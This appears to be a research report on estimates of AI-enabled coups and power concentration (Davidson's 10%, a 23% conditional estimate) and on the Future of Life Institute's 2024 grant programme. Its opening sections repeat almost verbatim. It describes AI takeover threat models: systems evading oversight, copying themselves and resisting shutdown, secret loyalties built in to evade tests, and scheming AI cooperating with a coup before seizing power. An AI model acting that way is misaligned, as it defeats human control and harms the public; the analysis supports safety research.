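# How estimates of human power grab risk affected AI safety funding and career advice, 2023 to 2026

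## Human power grabs, AI takeover and how funders and career advisers set priorities

AI safety is research and policy work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. When considering the worst outcomes, people in the field have mostly discussed people who misuse AI, for instance to build bioweapons, and AI systems that humans can no longer control. From 2023 to 2026, some researchers also began to separately estimate the probability that a small group of people would use AI to seize power. In the same years, several grant programmes, research organisations and the career adviser 80,000 Hours began to treat extreme concentration of power as a distinct and very high priority.

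Several of the documents in which funders and career advisers explained their priorities give no probability, or describe the likelihood as unknown. We therefore need to check both whether the estimates rose and whether funding and advice followed them.

### Who ends up in control

In this report, a *human power grab* means that a person or small group uses AI to help seize control of one or more governments by illegitimate means. Coups have always needed soldiers who obey and officials who keep the state running. Tom Davidson's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a forum post that introduces a longer report, describes a fictional coup that no longer needs them. The head of a US government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, into every later system. The military then deploys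 drones and tanks that run on those systems, and combat robots surround the White House on his orders. This is an *AI-enabled coup*, a human power grab in which someone seizes a state by using AI for work that once needed many human supporters.

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems pursuing their own goals take control from humans. The news outlet Axios described the usual version in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), where a system evades oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown and attacks infrastructure. This could happen without anyone wanting it, including the company that built the system. The main technical defence is *alignment*, making AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Alignment in this sense does nothing to stop those people from using AI to seize power.

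*Extreme power concentration* is a wider idea than a power grab. It means that a small group of people gains lasting control over the decisions that matter to everyone else, either through a power grab or through slower economic and political routes. 80,000 Hours covers it in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile (its term for an article on how pressing a problem is and what readers can do about it). The profile includes a fictional story about a government council that oversees all American AI development. One AI company supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 the systems of the two leading companies draft most of the council's proposals and filter what its other members read, so the executives don't need to seize the council outright, though they could.

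*Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and it requires no plot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and markets have served people reasonably well because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has much less reason to represent its citizens, even if elections continue.

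80,000 Hours sees no clear line between humans concentrating power and AI systems doing so, and expects many scenarios to involve some of both. In the comments on Davidson's post, one reader imagined a coup after which the AI systems are almost certain to end up in control, but keep the human leader in place for a while because it helps them in international politics. The leader still feels in charge. The commenters did not settle whether this would be a human takeover or an AI takeover.

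The case is more realistic than it looks because, as another comment in the same thread explained, a coup leader is badly placed to supervise the AI systems. Most humans would oppose the plan, so the leader cannot easily use humans to check the systems and has to trust the systems to carry out the seizure. If they are misaligned, the coup gives them an excellent opportunity to take power themselves.

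The word "illegitimate" is also hard to apply. An elected head of government can dismantle the courts and the press step by step, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the line between democratic backsliding and an executive coup is blurry and political. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events but report different probabilities of a power grab, because they disagree about what counts as illegitimate.

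### Splitting a catastrophe estimate

People who work on AI often express their worries as one number, p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios pointed out that some of them mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A stable world dictatorship run through obedient AI might count as doom for one person and not for another. Someone who hears only the number therefore cannot tell whether the catastrophe would leave people, AI or no one in charge.

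A person's estimate of AI takeover risk can be much lower than their estimate of overall risk. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post, charts the guesses of a well-known alignment researcher. Christiano guessed there was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. AI takeover accounted for 22 of those 46 percentage points.

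People who estimate the risk of human power grabs separately have to judge how bad those would be, a question they can skip if they use a single total. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a human takeover could plausibly be the worse of the two. He thinks current AI models are nicer, more patient and more honest than most people, and he expects future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. He also acknowledges that heavier training for economic output could make future systems less nice. This is weak evidence for predicting how either a human or an AI would rule, but the evidence for assuming that a human dictator must be better than an AI is no stronger.

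Davidson also argues, more cautiously, that preventing a human takeover would deserve effort even if it were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter objected that preventing it could do more harm than good. Suppose a human takeover destroys a tenth of the future's value, an AI takeover destroys all of it, and the human takeover happens early enough to prevent the AI one. Then anybody who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10% should prefer the human dictator to the risk of an AI takeover. Another participant doubted the premise. If AI systems help someone to seize a country and then hand over power as instructed, alignment was probably going well, and the AI takeover would probably not have happened anyway. On this view, a successful coup mostly replaces futures in which nobody takes over. The reply seems stronger to me than the objection only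 where the AI systems' obedience is good evidence of alignment, since a misaligned system might well cooperate with a dictator for a time.

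## Human power grabs, AI takeover and how funders and career advisers set priorities

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Its discussions of the worst outcomes have mostly been about people misusing AI, for instance to build bioweapons, and AI systems escaping human control. Between 2023 and 2026, some researchers also began to separately estimate the probability that a small group of people would use AI to seize power. Several grant programmes, research organisations and the career adviser 80,000 Hours began to treat extreme concentration of power as a distinct and very high priority during the same period.

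Several of the documents in which funders and career advisers explained their decisions give no probability, or describe the likelihood as unknown. The assumptions that estimates rose and that funding and advice followed them therefore both need checking.

### Who ends up in control

In a *human power grab*, as the term is used here, a person or small group uses AI to help seize control of one or more governments by illegitimate means. Coups have always needed soldiers who obey and officials who keep the state running. Tom Davidson's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a forum post that introduces a longer report, includes a fictional case in which the plotter needs neither. The head of a US government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, into every later system. The military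 then deploys drones and tanks that share this loyalty, and combat robots surround the White House on his orders. This is an *AI-enabled coup*, a human power grab in which AI helps seize a state by doing work that once needed many human supporters.

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems pursuing their own goals take control from humans. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) describes the usual version, in which a system evades oversight, copies itself, resists attempts to shut it down and attacks infrastructure. This could happen without anyone wanting it, including the company that built the system. The main technical defence is *alignment*, making AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Alignment in this sense does not prevent a power grab by those people.

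Extreme power concentration is a wider idea than a human power grab. It means that a small group of people gains lasting control over the decisions that matter to everyone else, either by a power grab or by slower economic and political routes. 80,000 Hours covers it in *Extreme power concentration*, one of its problem profiles, which are articles on how pressing a problem is and what readers can do about it. The profile includes an invented story about a council that oversees all American AI development. One AI company supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, the systems of two AI companies draft most of the council's proposals and filter what its other members read, so the executives have no need to seize the council outright, although they could.

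*Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. It requires no plot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and markets have served people reasonably well because they needed people's work. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to give its citizens a say, though it might still hold elections.

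80,000 Hours sees no clear line between humans concentrating power and AI systems doing so, and expects many scenarios to involve some of both. A commenter on Davidson's post imagined a coup after which the AI systems are almost certain to end up in control, but keep the human leader in place for a while because it is convenient for international politics. The leader still feels in charge. The discussion did not settle whether this would be a human takeover or an AI takeover.

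The case is more plausible than it looks. As another commenter in the same thread explained, most humans would oppose a coup, so its leader could not easily use humans to check the AI systems and would have to trust them to carry out the seizure of power. If those systems are misaligned, the coup gives them an excellent opportunity to take over.

The word "illegitimate" is also hard to apply. An elected head of government can dismantle the courts and the press step by step, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the line between democratic backsliding and an executive coup is blurry and political. Two forecasters who expect the same events could therefore report different probabilities of a power grab.

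### Splitting a catastrophe estimate

People who work on AI often summarise their worries as p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios pointed out that some use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A stable world dictatorship that rules through obedient AI might count as doom for one person and not for another. A p(doom) figure alone therefore doesn't show who, if anyone, would be in charge afterwards.

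Estimates of total risk can be much higher than estimates of the risk from AI takeover alone. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post, sets out guesses by Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and AI takeover accounted for 22 of those 46 percentage points.

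When human power grabs have their own risk estimate, people have to judge how bad they would be, which they can avoid when there is only a single total. Davidson argued in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a human takeover could plausibly be worse than an AI one. He considers current AI models much nicer, more patient and more honest than humans, and expects future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. He also allowed that heavier training for economic output could make future systems less nice. These points are weak evidence for how either kind of ruler would behave, but the assumption that a human dictator must be better than an AI has no stronger support.

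Davidson's post also makes the more cautious claim that preventing a human takeover would deserve effort even if it were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter objected that preventing a human takeover could then make things worse. Suppose a human takeover destroys a tenth of the future's value, an AI takeover destroys all of it, and the human takeover comes early enough to prevent the AI one. Then anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10% should prefer the human dictator to running that risk. Another participant replied that if AI systems help someone seize a country and then hand over power as instructed, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover probably would not have happened anyway, so a successful coup mostly displaces futures in which nobody takes over. This reply holds only to the extent that obedience is evidence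 of alignment, and a misaligned system might well cooperate with a dictator for a time.

The two probabilities also move in opposite directions. Progress on alignment lowers the chance of an AI takeover but, if nothing else changes, makes a human power grab easier, because a would-be dictator needs AI systems that obey. 80,000 Hours notes that people who fear that AI is misaligned may hesitate to attempt a power grab with it, since it might turn on them. Partly for this reason, some forecasters give a *conditional estimate*, a probability given some assumption, such as that superintelligence arrives and alignment is solved. Such an estimate can look alarming beside an unconditional one even when the two are consistent.

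The remedies for human power grabs and AI takeover are harder to separate than the probabilities. Davidson lists several that work against both, including audits for hidden objectives, monitoring of what AI systems do, and security against insiders who might tamper with training. Others are specific to human power grabs. For example, 80,000 Hours suggests writing contracts between AI developers and governments so that no single actor gains too much influence. It also warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make a power grab harder for a company and easier for a government official. The overlap in remedies makes funding harder to trace, because a funder could pay for the same audits as before and list them under a new category.

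### The organisations

Five organisations recur in this account. 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do the most good with their careers and publishes a list of the world problems it considers most pressing. Forethought is a research organisation where Davidson studies how fast AI might advance and how humans might use it to stage a coup, according to the host's introduction in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). The Future of Life Institute, an independent non-profit founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks and makes grants for that purpose. Longview Philanthropy advises donors and runs grant programmes. Coefficient Giving (2025), called Open Philanthropy until November of that year, finds and funds giving opportunities, largely with the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and says it has helped them give over $4 billion.

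They do not all draw the boundary of the problem in the same place. Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* includes, among the scenarios it warns about, one in which no human is in charge at all. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* keeps to control by a small group of people, and lists power-seeking AI as a separate risk that projects should avoid making worse. (A request for proposals, or RFP, is a funder's public call for applications on a stated subject.)

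The policy researchers Stead and Hobbs set a stricter threshold in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. AI must enable a few actors to acquire power, they must use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A coup in one country that collapsed after two years would be a human power grab but would not meet this threshold. A published probability of power grabs therefore never exactly measures the risk that a funder is paying to reduce.

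### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

Funders and career advisers have to choose between problems that have little in common. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* sets out three measures for comparing them, which the organisation developed with the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Coefficient Giving uses nearly the same three, which it calls importance, neglectedness and tractability.

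*Scale* is how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Removing a tenth of a large problem does more good than removing a tenth of a small one. The guide borrows an example from the physicist David MacKay, who calculated that Britain would save at most 0.01% of its energy use if nobody there ever left a phone charger plugged in again. Home insulation would save roughly a thousand times as much.

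*Neglectedness* is how few people and how little money are already devoted to a problem. Additional work usually achieves less as a problem receives more attention, because the easiest gains have already been made. A malaria charity, for instance, first sends medicine where the disease is most common and supplies are shortest, so later donations save fewer lives. 80,000 Hours allows for exceptions when fewer than a hundred people work on an issue, because each extra person may then add more than the one before. According to its profile of extreme power concentration, a few dozen people are working to reduce the risk from AI, so the issue falls within that range.

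*Solvability* is how much progress extra work would produce. Good intentions don't ensure progress. Scared Straight, an American programme that showed young offenders what prison was like, probably increased crime. For a problem with no track record, the guide also accepts bets with a small but realistic chance of a very large effect. Work against AI-enabled power grabs can only be a bet of this kind for now, because hardly anyone has tried it and it has no track record.

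The three measures do not include probability. This hardly matters for malaria, because the deaths are already happening, but an assessment of a catastrophe that may never come has to account for its likelihood. Advisers usually do this under scale, giving a disaster less weight if it probably won't occur. They can make that adjustment in words rather than numbers, though, and a very neglected problem can stay near the top of a list while its probability remains vague. Davidson, for example, summarizes the case for working on AI-enabled coups without a number: "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected".

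### Three tests

Three tests help show how much the probability estimates contributed to any single decision behind the shift in funding and career advice.

- Was a number public before the decision? An estimate that appeared afterwards cannot have prompted it, though a decision-maker may have heard private figures earlier.
- Did the decision cite the number? Silence does not prove that the number had no influence, but it leaves anyone who claims an influence without direct evidence.
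- Would the decision have differed had the number been half or double? Only the decision-maker's stated reasons can answer this, so the answer is always partly a guess. A funder who acts because almost nobody else works on a problem may well do the same at half the probability. One who is choosing between two problems that look about equally pressing may not.

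## The published probability estimates, 2023 to 2026

Paul Christiano's April 2023 post *My views on "doom"* predates separate estimates of the risk of human power grabs. It gives a 46% chance of an irreversibly messed-up future, with AI takeover accounting for 22 percentage points. The other 24 points cover everything else that might go wrong, which would have to include a small group seizing power.

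Someone who accepted all of Christiano's guesses could put the chance of a ruinous human power grab anywhere from zero to the remaining 24%. They could go higher only if they expected some plotters to lose control to their own AI systems afterwards, because part of the 22 points would then also have begun as coups. The two separate estimates that came later, 10% and 23%, both fall within this range, so readers cannot tell from Christiano's guesses whether he would have found them too high or too low.

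Other well-known estimates from those years cover different events. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. In the first, Hinton said 10% was a reasonable number to give governments for the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. In the second, from April 2024, he put the "existential threat" at more than 50%. The first number excludes a permanent dictatorship, which would not wipe out humanity. The second may include it, depending on what Hinton meant by "existential". The second number is more than five times the first, but it also describes a different event and has no 20-year limit.

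Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's level of understanding. They define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. If they are right, a human dictator would have little chance of ruling with its help.

### Davidson's 10%

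The earliest separate estimate in this section is Tom Davidson's, from 2025. He did not include it in *AI-enabled coups*, the long report he published that April with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report has chapters on capabilities, risk factors, paths to a coup and countermeasures, but none on how likely a coup is.

Davidson gave an estimate on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*. When the host, Gus Docker, asked about the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, Davidson guessed "10% or something" and added that he was thinking about the United States. If he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends, he would say maybe 2%. The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, includes a full transcript.

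The show notes list risk estimates for both 5 and 30 years, but Davidson gave no number for the shorter period. He said only that he couldn't rule out AI automating AI research within three years, a few people controlling superintelligence a year later, and a coup a year after that. He said he wouldn't think there was any risk within five years if it weren't possible for AI to speed up AI research.

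Davidson doesn't think the 10% risk is spread evenly over the 30 years. The scenarios he worries about most need AI that can do most AI research, or robots that can replace soldiers, and neither existed when he spoke. He also expects the danger to pass once AI systems run much of the government, economy and military, because people could then program them to keep power balanced, and a coup would be close to impossible unless most citizens wanted it. His 10% is therefore mostly the risk from one dangerous period whose date he doesn't know, so his five-year estimate can't be calculated by assuming the same risk every year, which would give about 0.35% a year, or 1.7% over five years. Someone who came to expect the dangerous period sooner would raise their five-year estimate a lot and might leave their 30-year estimate unchanged.

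Davidson had political as well as technical reasons for the number. In his view, the United States had no interest in regulating AI companies, and its president was using sophisticated legal strategies, often successfully, to extend his own power. He thought little was constraining company leaders or the executive branch, the two groups he considers most able to stage an AI-enabled coup.

He also named indicators to watch, including how far the leading AI company is ahead of its rivals, how much of the government and military AI has automated, and how much Congress and the courts know about dangerous capabilities. By default, he expected many of these to get worse and none to get better. The first showed little sign of worsening a year later. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another.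 This is only mildly reassuring, because both she and Davidson worry that a small lead could become large once AI does the research.

### How he got to 10%

In August 2025, AXRP host Daniel Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, this time without a time limit. Davidson again said 10% if he had to pluck a number, but called it "very made up". He said his rough probability for AI takeover was about the same.

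Filan then asked why the number wasn't higher or lower, and Davidson's answer is the closest thing to a method behind it. He started with conditions he considered fairly likely. Very few companies would develop superintelligence. The government could take control of how they used it, and if it didn't, power would sit with chief executives who face few effective checks. Those executives would probably want somewhat more influence than they had. As an example, Davidson said Elon Musk was already altering the chatbot Grok's instructions to make it promote political views Musk liked.

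Two further steps seemed less likely to him. Someone at the top of a company would have to do something egregious, such as building in a secret loyalty, before the world had put checks in place. The plan would then have to work technically. He suggested 40% for each step:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

That is 16%, which Davidson treated as roughly 10%. A joint probability of about 0.6 for the "fairly likely" conditions would close the gap, since 0.16 × 0.6 is just under 0.10, but he didn't supply that factor.

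Partway through the answer, he noticed that his estimate might be too low. The two steps mainly describe a coup by a company, but a head of government might also seize power, so perhaps he should add the probabilities of the two routes. If each had a 10% chance, the total would be 20%, or 19% if the routes were independent. At 16% each, it would be about 30%. He didn't revise his headline figure. His reasoning is consistent with anything from about 10% to 30%, and he had picked the number before he began to explain it.

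Davidson's two 10% figures, for coups and for AI takeover, can't simply be added either, because the two risks may overlap. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about the 80,000 Hours article on power concentration, records a complaint that most takeover scenarios will involve both humans and AI systems seeking power. Davidson didn't say how much overlap he expected, so his total could be anywhere from 10%, if coups and AI takeovers always occurred together, to 20%, if they never did.

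### Which coups he thinks likely

Davidson has given a rough ranking of the kinds of coup in interviews, but he has not published a separate probability for each. In a conversation with 80,000 Hours, he divided them into military coups, autocratisation (an elected leader removing the checks on their own power) and what he calls self-built hard power (a group creating its own armed forces and economic might).

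Military coups have the longest historical record. Davidson counts more than 200 successful ones in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies, so the count is some evidence about the risk of coups worldwide but very little about the risk in the United States. He also thinks the record could be misleading, because an automated military may have weaknesses that a human one doesn't.

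He finds autocratisation more worrying as a starting point. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power, and Hungary's democracy had looked robust before Viktor Orbán. On AXRP, he said that mature democracies have recently looked much less resistant to autocratisation than to military coups. AI would help such a leader by replacing officials who might refuse an order.

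He considers autocracies even more exposed. He thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of an *executive coup*, a coup by a sitting leader, because their leaders have already completed at least the first half of the process. He gave no number, and conceded that people might call it cementing the existing system in such a country. His 10% covers only the United States, so a figure for an AI-enabled coup in at least one country would have to be higher, perhaps much higher.

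Self-built hard power has loose precedents, such as the new technologies that helped Britain build an empire. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that it would be new for a group inside one country to develop such technologies quickly enough to overthrow its own government.

He argued in the same interview that secret loyalties are strictly more plausible, technically, than scheming, in which an AI system acquires hidden goals by accident and conceals them. With a secret loyalty, skilled people may be working hard to install the hidden goal and make sure that tests miss it. If he is right, a forecaster who takes scheming seriously should think secret loyalties at least as feasible, but would still need to consider separately whether anyone would try to create them.

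Davidson told AXRP that a real automated military would contain hundreds of specialised systems, which military contractors might inspect for flaws. It could be too hard for a company's AI to plant loyalties in all of them. But he suggested that a coup could still succeed if 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

### The 23% estimate of November 2026

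*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives the next separate estimate, which looks much higher, at about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. LessWrong user nonplus posted the piece on the forum on 26 November 2026 as a link to Forethought's newsletter.

The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and alignment being solved. Assuming that alignment is solved raises the estimate, because it rules out futures in which AI systems take over and means that every would-be dictator would have obedient AI systems.

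nonplus is open about the method. The ranges are wide, and they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more fine-grained gut estimates. The model can keep the parts consistent with the whole, and it lets a critic dispute one input at a time. It doesn't add any evidence about how often such things happen, and no such evidence exists.

The way a forecaster breaks up the problem can also affect the estimate. Davidson multiplied the probabilities of steps that all have to go right for the plotter, so each extra step lowers the result. Adding up several routes, any one of which would be enough, as nonplus did, gives a higher result with each route included. Two people with much the same picture of the world could reach different estimates for this reason alone.

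Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two most likely routes are those nonplus labels A1, in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and D2, in which a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company.

A1 stretches the idea of a power grab. The autocrat already rules at home and might come to control the future by winning a technological race, without seizing any office. This is extreme power concentration, but not clearly a human power grab. It also fits with Davidson's view on AXRP. He thought a dictator in a weak country would matter less if you care mainly about the very long term, because stronger countries would decide most of what happens, but an autocracy that has overtaken the democracies is no longer weak in that sense.

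D2 combines two routes that Davidson had treated as alternatives. A head of government has legal authority and commands the armed forces, and a company has the AI systems. Each would normally check the other, so an alliance between them removes both obstacles. If alliances are one of the most likely routes, then adding separate estimates for the company and government routes, as Davidson considered doing, could miss a substantial part of the risk.

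nonplus writes that routes "involving an AI company leader only" add up to about 8%. This could mean that the routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government come to 8%, or that all the routes with a company leader in them come to just 8%. The first reading makes more sense of the explanation that follows, which is that a company has to get past its own government, and that the government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. In D2 the government is on the company's side. On this reading, company leaders acting without a head of government make up about a third of the total risk.

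Cotra's essay gives a reason to doubt that governments will remain able to stop a company. She argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, until every country's military depends on it completely. A government might then have to use systems a company built to confront that same company. Cotra doesn't give a probability in this argument, so she may well agree with 8%. But anyone who expects governments to become that dependent before they notice the danger should put the company routes higher than nonplus does.

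### Putting the figures on the same footing

The table shows what each number measures. The number in Christiano's row is a remainder, and he never offered it as an estimate of the risk of human power grabs.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Period | Conditions | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future by some means other than AI takeover | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI | Personal guess | 24% (46% minus 22%) |
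| Davidson, 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's transcript | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | None | Personal guess | About 10% |
| Davidson, August 2025, on AXRP | AI-enabled coup in the United States | None given | None | Personal guess, then two rough steps | About 10% |
| nonplus, November 2026 | Fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future | No end date | Superintelligence this century and solved alignment | Gut estimates and a simple model | About 23% |

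A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that the estimated risk had more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. To check this, one has to convert the conditional estimate into an unconditional one:

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

E is the event that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, and C is the condition that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. The vertical bar means "given that". The first half of the formula is the risk in futures where C holds, and the second half is the risk in all other futures.

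nonplus supplies only P(E | C), which is 23%. For an illustration, suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 60% chance that alignment is solved if it does. These two inputs are invented for the example. The condition then holds with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the first half of the formula is:

0.23 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.11

If the condition has a 48% chance of holding, a 23% conditional estimate is compatible with an unconditional estimate of about 11% (0.23 × 0.48), close to Davidson's 10%. Conversely, if all of Davidson's 10% came from futures in which the condition holds, his conditional estimate would be about 21% (0.10 ÷ 0.48).

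The 11% is a minimum for these inputs because it leaves out the other 52% of futures, in which people might still seize lasting control with less capable AI, or with misaligned systems that cooperated for long enough. A 2% chance of that in those futures would add about one percentage point. Davidson thinks that today's systems could already do a good deal of surveillance and online censorship, but that one person could gain complete control only with very powerful AI. If he is right, the omitted risk is probably small.

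The result depends heavily on the invented inputs. This table shows the same calculation with other values, again excluding futures in which the condition fails.

| Chance that alignment is solved, if superintelligence arrives | 60% chance of superintelligence | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| 60% | 8% | 11% | 13% |
| 90% | 12% | 17% | 20% |

Forecasts of AI progress give some guidance on the columns. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that Kokotajlo sees a 10–20% chance of a long plateau in AI progress. A long plateau could still end before 2100, so his probability of superintelligence this century might be above 90%.

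The rows are much harder to settle. Somebody as pessimistic about alignment as Bensinger and colleagues might give it a 10% chance of being solved. If they also gave superintelligence an 80% chance, they could accept nonplus's 23% in full and still report an unconditional risk of about 2%. If good news about alignment later raised their 10% to 60%, their risk estimate would rise from 2% to 11%, even though they had learned nothing new about politicians, company leaders or coups. Someone's estimate of the risk of a human power grab can therefore rise because they have become less worried about AI takeover.

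The conversion accounts for the estimates' different conditions, but they still cover different events. Davidson's figure covers one country, while A1, one of nonplus's two largest routes, is about an autocracy overtaking the democracies. If, again only for illustration, A1 accounts for 5 of the 23 points, the remaining 18 would convert to about 9%, slightly below Davidson's figure instead of slightly above it.

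Other differences have the opposite effect. A coup in the United States would count towards Davidson's 10% even if the new regime collapsed, or if 40 generals ran it together, but neither would meet nonplus's definition. Davidson thinks an American dictator would be more likely than an American democracy to try to dominate the world. Today several companies compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down, and many Americans have friendly views of other countries. A dictator could ignore everyone else's interests and force the companies to charge extortionate prices. But Davidson hasn't said how likely an American coup would be to end in control of the future, and without that number nobody can convert one forecast into the other.

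The estimates also cover different periods. Davidson's 30 years end around 2055, while nonplus allows superintelligence to arrive as late as 2100. This may matter less if the dangerous period comes early, as Davidson thinks it could.

### Did the estimates rise?

These numbers do not show that estimates rose, because they include no case where the same person or panel of forecasters later gave a higher figure for the same event under the same conditions.

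Davidson estimated the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States twice in 2025. Both estimates were about 10%, but only one had a time limit. They are weak evidence that his view was stable that year, and they don't show what he thought in 2023 or what he thinks now. Christiano's remainder and nonplus's 23% each come from a single date. Davidson's and nonplus's estimates differ in event, period and conditions as well as forecaster. After a rough conversion, they are about one percentage point apart, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

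This kind of test is possible for other AI forecasts. Rodriguez reports that Kokotajlo's median date for superintelligence was 2027 when he first published the scenario *AI 2027*, and that it later moved to 2029. Because the forecaster is the same and the question is roughly the same, the two dates show the direction and size of the change. Nobody in the table has published a comparable series of estimates for human power grabs.

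The list of estimates is probably incomplete, because people in this field often give probabilities in podcasts and comment threads. It contains no separate figure from Will MacAskill, Lukas Finnveden, Kokotajlo or Ryan Greenblatt, who all write about closely related questions and may have given one somewhere. Private estimates could also have risen without being published. For example, a funder who talked regularly to Davidson might have heard his number long before Docker asked for it.

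The public figures do show a change in how many people gave a separate number. Christiano gave none in 2023, Davidson gave one in 2025, and nonplus posted another, 23%, on 26 November 2026. That makes two people at most, since nonplus could be a pseudonym for someone already on the list, and both have a connection to Forethought. The 23% cannot have prompted any funding or career-advice decision made before it was posted, unless the decision-makers had seen it in private. Davidson's 10% is the only other separate public figure here that could have influenced those earlier decisions.

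## The Future of Life Institute's grant programme on power concentration

In the summer of 2024, the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects to mitigate AI-driven power concentration. This was the first known grant programme devoted to the subject, and 80,000 Hours later said it knew of no other public funding round of its kind. The institute funded 13 projects.

### Dates and money

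The Future of Life Institute was already inviting applications on 11 July 2024, when it published the podcast episode *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power* (2024), although it later wrote that it had released the call "last fall" (autumn 2024). In its newsletter of 1 August, *New $4 million grants program!*, it announced that a first round of review had begun that week and that a second would follow on 15 September. It then moved the final deadline to 31 October. It published its records of the awards in July 2025, more than eight months after applications closed.

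The programme was large by the standards of the team that ran it. The same newsletter announced the results of two earlier calls, on AI for development goals and on global institutions to govern AI. Together they produced 16 grants of $15,000 each, or $240,000 in total. For power concentration, the institute expected to give $100,000 to $500,000 per project.

The 13 awards total about $5.6 million by secondary tallies, 40% more than the advertised maximum. The institute's own records allow a partial check. The largest award was $1,661,750 to the *OpenMined Foundation* (2025). The institute also gave $315,975 to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), $157,565 to the *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025) and $80,300 to *Formation Research* (2025). A $350,000 grant, *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025), probably belongs to the programme too, although its record has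 no project summary.

These five projects received $2,565,590 together. If the $5.6 million total is right, the other eight received about $380,000 each on average, well within the range the institute had expected, so the total is plausible. OpenMined received about 30% of it.

### What the institute meant by power

The Future of Life Institute said power could mean political authority, control over what people see and pay attention to, or ownership of a decisive share of the world's money, labour or materials. It argued that power has historically combined all three.

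The institute then described two ways people could end up with too much power. Governments could use AI for surveillance and to manipulate social media until democracy collapsed, or AI companies could become monopolies more powerful than elected governments. In both cases, most people would permanently lose their economic and political influence. These scenarios are very close to extreme power concentration, but the institute did not describe anyone carrying out a coup.

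Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, explained the reasons for the call in an episode of the Future of Life Institute podcast. She worried that AI might let a single private company choose humanity's future without outside checks, and even run its own digital surveillance state across national borders. She saw the danger in the large general-purpose systems that only a handful of companies were building, not in AI in general, which she thought could also spread power more widely.

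Javorsky also said that none of this required superintelligence, because existing technology was already leading towards a world in which most people had little say. Davidson's main coup scenarios depend on much more capable systems. Someone who expected such systems to take 50 years could dismiss his scenarios for now and still accept her case for the grants.

### What it asked applicants to do

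The institute suggested 13 topics, including publicly controlled AI, income redistribution, safe ways to release AI models openly, and legal action against abuses of power in the AI sector. None mentioned coups, armed forces or hidden loyalties, though applicants could propose other subjects.

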